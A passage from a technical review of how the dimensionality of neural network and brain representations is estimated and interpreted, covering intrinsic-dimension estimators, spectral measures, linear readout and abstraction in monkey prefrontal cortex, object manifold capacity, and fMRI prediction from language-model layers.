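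The height of the hump depends on the version of the estimator. At the peaks, the preferred version returned 115 to 248 dimensions, while a version that also matched the average angle between neighbours returned 17 to 37. The simulated points of unequal length suggest why. The nearest neighbours of a long vector tend to be short vectors, and the directions to them are unusually close together. No ball in the reference set has such a small average angle, and this mismatch lowers the estimate. For the 70-dimensional points, matching the average angle gave about 23, and ignoring it gave about 67. Dividing each point by its known scaling factor raised the angle-matching estimate to 72.

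The higher values may well be closer to the truth for the networks too, but the networks' true dimension is unknown. Estimates for raw images disagree as widely. Huang and colleagues cite work by Stanczuk and colleagues in which a method based on diffusion models, a type of image generator, gave 66 to 152 dimensions for individual handwritten digits, whereas MLE gave about 14 for the dataset.

### Spectral entropy and shuffled text

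Schulte and Rügamer interpret the hump differently. They conclude that the estimates probably reflect how widely the variance spreads over linear directions. They computed the spectral entropy of the centred representations at every layer, and its profile closely resembled the GRIDE profile in all three language models. The profiles were also similar in vision transformers and convolutional networks. However, the evidence is a visual comparison of curves with separate vertical scales, and two curves that both rise and fall can look alike for different reasons.

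There is nevertheless a reason to expect some connection. For two independent points from a Gaussian cloud, the squared distance has mean $2\sum_i\lambda_i$ and variance $8\sum_i\lambda_i^2$. Its standard deviation, as a share of the mean, is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{D_{PR}}}.$$

As the participation ratio grows, distances between points become more alike, so the ratios of neighbour distances approach one and the estimated dimension rises. In a sample too sparse to show finer structure, a neighbour method would largely measure how widely the variance is spread across directions. This argument applies more directly to the participation ratio than to the entropy, though the two often rise together.

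The spectrum cannot fully explain the TwoNN estimates in every network. As a control, Ansuini and colleagues generated a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance as a layer of VGG-16, and it had a far higher TwoNN estimate than the layer itself. In the speech recogniser, the TwoNN estimate rose while the participation ratio fell.

Lee and colleagues found that shuffling sentences lowered TwoNN and raised the 99% explained-variance count. This seems to contradict the entropy interpretation too, but both can hold if shuffling concentrates much of the variance in a few directions and adds a long tail of weak ones, because this can lower the entropy while raising the 99% count. For example, suppose coherent text has 40 equal eigenvalues and shuffled text has the earlier spectrum B, with half the variance in one direction and the rest in 100 weak ones. Shuffling then raises the 99% count from 40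 to 99 but lowers the exponential of the entropy from 40 to 20.

Settling this would require computing the spectral entropy at every layer on the same coherent and shuffled sentences as TwoNN and the 99% count, with the final word kept in place. If the entropy falls along with TwoNN, the result is consistent with Schulte and Rügamer's interpretation, even in its hardest case so far. If it rises along with the 99% count, TwoNN must be sensitive to some aspect of the points' arrangement that the spread of variance does not capture. Repeating Ansuini and colleagues' Gaussian control at each layer of a language model would be a second test, since a hump that comes from the spectrum alone should also appear in the artificial point clouds.

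## Evidence from readout and brain recordings on compression and abstraction

Even with a perfectly accurate estimator, researchers would still need to work out how a high or low dimension affects later stages. In the simplest case, a unit in the next layer responds when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. This makes it a linear classifier, which divides the space of representations with a flat boundary. The information it can read out depends on how many ways a flat boundary can divide the cloud of representations.

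### Eight conditions on a cube

More linear dimensions allow more divisions. If eight points span $n$ dimensions and have no special alignment, the number of ways in which a linear classifier can answer "yes" to some and "no" to the others is

$$2\sum_{k=0}^{n}\binom{7}{k}.$$

This gives 16 ways on a line, 58 in a plane, 128 in three dimensions and all 256 in seven.

Intrinsic dimension sets no such limit. The curve $(t,t^2,\dots,t^7)$ has an intrinsic dimension of one, yet a linear classifier can split any eight distinct points on it in all 256 ways. The classifier uses the sign of a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant. This sum can be any polynomial in $t$ of degree at most 7, and such a polynomial can have any chosen signs at eight distinct values of $t$.

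This flexibility can have a drawback when the points represent combinations of variables. Suppose a set of objects differs in colour, shape and size, with two values each, which makes eight conditions. One code gives each variable its own axis, with values $-1$ and $1$, so the conditions sit at the corners of a cube and span three dimensions. A flat boundary can make only 7 of the 35 possible splits into two groups of four. Three of the 7 separate the values of a single variable, and the other four are majority votes among the three variables. No flat boundary can separate the red round and blue square objects from the red square and blue round ones.

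The cube does support generalisation to new combinations. If a classifier learns to tell red from blue on three of the four combinations of shape and size, its boundary will be perpendicular to the colour axis, so it will also classify the fourth combination correctly.

A different code puts all eight conditions at equal distances from each other, for example by giving each condition its own unit. The conditions then span seven dimensions, and a linear classifier can make all 35 balanced splits. But with one unit per condition, training on six conditions leaves the weights for the other two units at zero, so the classifier gives both new conditions the same score and can't separate them.

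An intermediate arrangement has both advantages. One example is the cube with each corner moved half a unit in its own direction, perpendicular to the cube and to every other corner's direction.

| Arrangement | Dimensions spanned | Participation ratio | Balanced splits without error | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 3 | 3 | 7 of 35 | Perfect |
| Distorted cube | 7 | 3.24 | 35 of 35 | Perfect |
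| Equal distances | 7 | 7 | 35 of 35 | Chance |

The pushes make 28 more splits possible but add little variance, so the participation ratio barely rises. The extra splits are sensitive to noise. The gap between the two groups is 2.03 for a split by colour but only 0.35 for a split by whether an even number of variables equal 1, so much less noise would spoil the second split. Intrinsic dimension can't distinguish the three arrangements, because it is 0 for any set of eight isolated points.

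### Abstract variables in the monkey brain

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, looked for such arrangements in two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four images and had to either release a button or keep holding it. Correct responses earned a reward for two of the images. The rules switched between two sets, called contexts, without warning every 50 to 70 trials. Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, and context, reward value and correct action correspond to three of the 35 balanced splits of these conditions. After a switch, the monkeys usually got the first image wrong but did better than chance on images they had not yet seen under the new rules, so they had evidently inferred the change of context.

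The researchers trained a linear decoder for each split on some of the conditions and tested it on the rest. They call a variable abstract if this cross-condition generalisation is significantly better than it would be for randomly placed conditions. To measure flexibility, they trained decoders on all eight conditions and averaged their accuracy over the 35 splits. They call this average accuracy the shattering dimensionality, although it does not count dimensions. A high average does not rule out a cube, because even on a noiseless cube the best linear decoders would average 0.89. They would misplace only one or two conditions in most of the splits they can't separate perfectly.

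The recordings covered 629 neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and 749 in two areas of the prefrontal cortex, the dorsolateral and the anterior cingulate. Just before the neurons could respond to a new image, decoders could read out most of the 35 splits of the previous trial's conditions, but very few splits generalised. Context and value were abstract in this sense in all three areas. Action was abstract only in the two prefrontal areas, although an ordinary decoder could also read it out in the hippocampus.

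The average accuracy over all splits was between 0.70 and 0.75. To test whether a cube could account for this, Bernardi and colleagues simulated noisy box-shaped arrangements with side lengths that reproduced the observed generalisation. None of the 100 simulations for each area reached the measured average, so the real arrangement is closer to the distorted cube. They also confirm that a dimension based on principal components can be low when the average accuracy is high.

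Both the dimension from principal components and the average accuracy rose once the image appeared, the latter to 0.88 or 0.89. The researchers attribute this to the decision, which requires combining image and context nonlinearly. Decoders could still read context from the dorsolateral area with about 90% accuracy, but they no longer generalised to new conditions. A variable can therefore be present in a representation without being abstract.

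A link between abstraction and behaviour is less certain. On trials where the monkeys made mistakes, the generalisation score for context fell by 0.07 to 0.11, a significant drop in every area. Ordinary decoding fell by nearly as much, 0.05 to 0.07 on average, but the uncertainty was about three times as large and the drop was not significant. The data therefore don't establish that mistakes affect the abstract format more than they affect the amount of information about context.

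Training can produce the same geometry. Bernardi and colleagues trained a small network to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd and whether it was greater than 4. In the last hidden layer, linear decoders averaged 0.96 accuracy over all 35 ways of splitting the eight digits into two equal groups, but they generalised across digits only for the two splits the network was trained to report.

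A neural population can represent a variable abstractly without having neurons dedicated to it. Rotating a cube in the space of neural activity preserves its shape but makes each neuron respond to a mixture of variables. Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, found that as people chased virtual prey with a joystick, their hippocampal neurons responded to combinations of gaze direction and the positions of the participant, the prey and a predator.

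### Two meanings of abstraction

Bernardi and colleagues call a variable abstract if conditions have a regular linear arrangement, and the most regular arrangement has only as many dimensions as there are variables. Cheng and colleagues use "abstraction phase" for a peak in the estimated intrinsic dimension of a language model's representations. The word thus refers to low linear dimension in the first case and high intrinsic dimension in the second.

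The two uses need not conflict, because they compare the dimension with different baselines. Ten binary variables give 1,024 conditions. A cube-like code for them has 10 linear dimensions, far fewer than the 1,023 that an unstructured code could span. But if the previous layer represented only five of the variables, the dimension has doubled from one layer to the next. With continuous variables, the intrinsic dimension would double too. A layer can therefore gain dimensions by representing more variables in an abstract format.

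It is not known whether this happens at the peak in language models. Cheng and colleagues showed that probes can read out syntax and meaning there, but Bernardi and colleagues found that good decoding doesn't guarantee generalisation to new conditions. Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing such generalisation when they evaluated a classifier of word patterns on a vocabulary it wasn't trained on.

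### A third dimension, defined by classification

Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, derived a dimension from the task of telling objects apart. In each layer, the responses to images of one kind of object, such as dogs, form a cloud called an object manifold. Suppose a layer with $N$ units represents $P$ objects, and each object gets a random yes-or-no label. The layer's classification capacity is the largest ratio $P/N$ at which a flat boundary can usually put every object's manifold entirely on the correct side.

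If each object were a single point, the capacity would be 2. At the other extreme, let each object fill a flat subspace of $D$ dimensions that extends without limit. The boundary must then run parallel to all these subspaces, which uses up $PD$ of the $N$ dimensions. The $P$ centres have to be separable in the $N-PD$ dimensions that remain, which works up to $P=2(N-PD)$. Solving for the ratio gives

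$$\frac{P}{N}=\frac{1}{D+\tfrac12}.$$

A layer with 4,096 units could therefore handle about 51 such objects with 80 dimensions each, or 200 with 20 dimensions each.

Real objects are bounded and vary more in some directions than in others, so Cohen and colleagues consider only the points that determine the position of the decision boundary. Each object contributes at most one of these anchor points, which moves when the labels or positions of the other objects change. The manifold radius measures how far the anchor points lie from the object's centre, relative to the distance between objects, and the manifold dimension measures how many directions these points spread over.

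This manifold dimension differs from both the linear and the intrinsic dimension of the cloud, although all three equal $D$ for a round $D$-dimensional ball. For $M$ random points, the manifold dimension is about $0.73M$, while the intrinsic dimension is 0 and the linear span has up to $M-1$ dimensions. Cohen and colleagues shifted a picture horizontally and vertically to create a surface with two intrinsic dimensions. No Lipschitz layer can raise the intrinsic dimension, but the manifold dimension rose in the intermediate layers of real networks.

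For photographs from 50 ImageNet categories, the manifold dimension in AlexNet fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20 in the last, and the manifold radius fell from above 1.4 to 0.8. The capacity began at the level expected for unstructured points and ended about ten times higher. An untrained network showed little improvement, as did the trained network when the researchers shuffled the images among the categories.

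Replacing the object manifolds with balls makes it possible to compare the effects of dimension and radius. Balls with each layer's actual dimension but the input's radius had 90% of the full capacity in early layers and 55% in the last ones. Balls with each layer's actual radius but the input's dimension showed little improvement in capacity. The fall in manifold dimension therefore accounts for most of the gain.

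Training also made the centres of the objects less correlated, which increased capacity further. Good separation thus involves compressing each object while spreading the objects over more independent directions. A single dimensionality estimate for the entire cloud combines these two changes, so it may rise, fall or stay the same as separation improves.

### Linear dimension and the prediction of visual cortex

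Neuroscientists often judge a network as a model of the brain by how well weighted sums of its features predict neural responses to new images. In *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, Elmoznino and Bonner (2024) compared this score with the participation ratio in 568 layers from 46 convolutional networks. They averaged each channel over all positions before computing the ratio. The neural responses came from 168 recording sites in two monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area that supports object recognition.

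Layers with a higher participation ratio predicted the responses better. The relationship also held among layers at the same depth, within supervised, self-supervised and untrained networks, and for fMRI recordings of a human object area. It was weaker in most earlier visual areas and absent in the monkeys' V1.

A linear fit can recover a neural response only if some weighted sum of the layer's features reproduces it. A layer with many strong directions is more likely to contain the ones the fit needs, even if the brain's own representation has few dimensions. Elmoznino and Bonner therefore stress that their result does not reveal the dimensionality of visual cortex. The fMRI comparison described earlier, in which both dimensions rose along the ventral stream, addresses cortical dimensionality more directly.

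The fitting method also contributes to the relationship. With unlimited noiseless data, ordinary linear regression would make the same predictions after any invertible rescaling of the features, even if the rescaling changed the participation ratio. For the monkey recordings, the researchers used partial least squares with 25 components, a method that favours directions with large variance. The participation ratio matters in practice because data are limited and methods like this one give little weight to directions with small variance.

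Elmoznino and Bonner also tested how well the layers support learning new categories. They took 50 categories that none of the networks had trained on, averaged the representations of 50 images from each, and assigned new images to the nearest average. Layers with a higher participation ratio gave higher accuracy. Their explanation is that the variation within a category spreads over more directions, so less of it falls along the line between any two category centres. For points scattered evenly through a ball of radius 1, the standard deviation along any one line is

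$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d+2}},$$

or 0.33 in seven dimensions and 0.1 in 98.

This is compatible with Cohen and colleagues' finding that fewer dimensions per object improve separation. They define the radius as variation per direction, so adding dimensions at a fixed radius makes an object larger overall. In the ball example, the overall radius is fixed, so adding dimensions makes the object narrower along each line. Elmoznino and Bonner also measured the participation ratio across all images, not within each object. Their results are also compatible with Ansuini and colleagues' finding that more accurate classifiers had a lower estimated intrinsic dimension in the last hidden layer, because that comparison measured a different kind of dimension and used the categories the networks had trained on.

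Conwell and colleagues tested a varied set of trained networks, including transformers, and found no correlation between linear dimension and how well the networks predicted activity in visual cortex. Elmoznino and Bonner reply that architecture and normalisation affect the participation ratio independently of what a network learns, and that Conwell and colleagues did not separate channels from positions. In Elmoznino and Bonner's own data, the relationship was weaker when they kept the positions instead of pooling over them. Their reply is reasonable, but it limits their claim to comparisons between similar convolutional networks measured with pooling.

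### Intrinsic dimension and fMRI prediction by layer

The middle layers of language models usually predict brain activity better than the last layers. Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, attribute this to the abstraction phase that Cheng and colleagues described. Three people each listened to 20 hours of podcast stories in an fMRI scanner. The researchers predicted the activity of every voxel from each layer of four models, and estimated each layer's dimension on a separate set of texts. They then correlated prediction performance with dimension across layers.

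| Measure | OPT-125M | OPT-1.3B | OPT-13B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIDE estimate | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 99% explained-variance count | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Participation ratio | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.85 | −0.05 |

The correlations are high, but not only for intrinsic dimension. The 99% count correlates with performance as well as GRIDE does in one model, better in another and only slightly worse in the other two. Since the predictions come from linear regression, a larger number of usable linear directions could explain the result, and intrinsic dimension might correlate with performance only because it correlates with the 99% count. A few dominant directions might explain the near-zero correlation for the participation ratio in Pythia.

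Cheng and Antonello also followed Pythia through nine stages of training. Prediction performance and estimated intrinsic dimension grew together, with a correlation of 0.94 over all layers and stages, and by the end of training both peaked at layer 13. The match therefore probably doesn't just reflect a layer's position in the network. But many other properties of a model also improve during training, so the shared growth doesn't establish that dimension causes better prediction.

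The researchers propose that the layers before the peak build an abstract representation and those after it prepare the next token. In OPT-1.3B, for example, layer 17 predicts brain activity best, and the error in predicting the next token begins to fall sharply there. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* supports part of this account with fMRI and with electrodes on the surface of the brain in nine people. In language models, next-token prediction improves through the last layer but brain prediction peaks at an intermediate layer, so next-token prediction can't explain which layer matches the brain best. Linear and intrinsic dimension remain competing explanations, and telling them apart would require layers where one rises while the other falls.

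### Compression with and without loss of information

"Compression" can mean a geometric change, in which a cloud of representations takes up fewer directions or coordinates, or a loss of information about the input. A layer loses information when it gives different inputs the same representation, so no later stage can distinguish them.

Either kind of compression can occur without the other. An invertible stretch can lower the participation ratio without losing information. Conversely, a layer that maps each point on a circle from angle $\theta$ to angle $2\theta$ loses information without reducing dimension. It sends opposite points to the same output, which loses one bit, but the output is still a full circle, with an intrinsic dimension of 1 and a participation ratio of 2.

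A fall in the true intrinsic dimension is stronger evidence of loss. If a layer continuously maps a smooth two-dimensional sheet onto a curve, it must send some different points on the sheet to the same place. But a fall in the estimated dimension doesn't imply that any points have merged, as the handwritten digits with added brightness showed.

A claim that a layer loses information about its input therefore needs a direct test, such as training a flexible decoder to reconstruct the input from the layer's output. Failure to reconstruct the input suggests that information was lost but does not prove it, because a better decoder might succeed. In the speech recogniser, neither the falling participation ratio nor the rising TwoNN estimate tests whether the sound can be recovered from the last layers, although the first might suggest that these layers discard part of it and the second might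 suggest the opposite.

If a brain area shrinks a signal until it is much weaker than the noise, later areas can no longer recover it reliably, even though the shrinking would be reversible without noise. When there is noise, the amount of variance in a direction therefore affects how much information survives.

### Nuisance variables, separable classes and concepts

Researchers often infer from a fall in dimension that a layer has discarded nuisance variables, such as the position or lighting of an object. The appropriate test is to decode each variable from the layer with a flexible method. Suppose 1,000 points lie scattered over a square sheet, with one side for an object's shape and the other for its position, and a layer shrinks the position side by a factor of 10,000. The TwoNN estimate and the participation ratio are now both close to 1, but the next layer can restore the position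 exactly. Linear dimension can also rise when a layer discards a variable, as the cylinder that lost a coordinate showed. Cohen and colleagues did not examine whether the later layers still represent an object's pose, so their capacity results don't show whether those layers discard it.

Showing that a layer makes classes linearly separable requires training a linear classifier on some examples and testing it on others, or measuring the capacity. A low intrinsic dimension isn't enough. For example, two concentric rings each have an intrinsic dimension of one, but no straight line separates them. Adding the squared distance from the centre as a third coordinate makes them separable without changing the intrinsic dimension. A high linear dimension increases the number of possible splits, but it doesn't guarantee the one the task requires. For example, 100 independent binary variables span 100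 dimensions, but no flat boundary can separate the cases where the first two variables agree from those where they differ.

Testing whether a layer forms abstract concepts requires new combinations of features, as Bernardi and colleagues used. A rise in estimated intrinsic dimension is poor evidence by itself, because it also occurred in Ansuini and colleagues' network with shuffled labels, which had only memorised arbitrary answers. A low linear dimension can be just as misleading. For example, four objects can be represented in one dimension, the fewest possible, by a line with the order red square, blue square, blue circle, red circle. Blue is to the right of red among the squares but to the left among the circles, so a classifier that learns colour from the squares fails on the circles.

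A similar experiment on a language model could vary sentiment and subject matter independently. Researchers would train a linear classifier on positive and negative reviews of films and books, then test it on hotel reviews, repeating this at every layer. If accuracy on hotel reviews peaked at the same layers as the estimated intrinsic dimension, the hump in dimension would coincide with abstraction in Bernardi and colleagues' sense. If only accuracy on film and book reviews peaked there, a classifier could read sentiment from those layers, but they would not represent it as an abstract variable.
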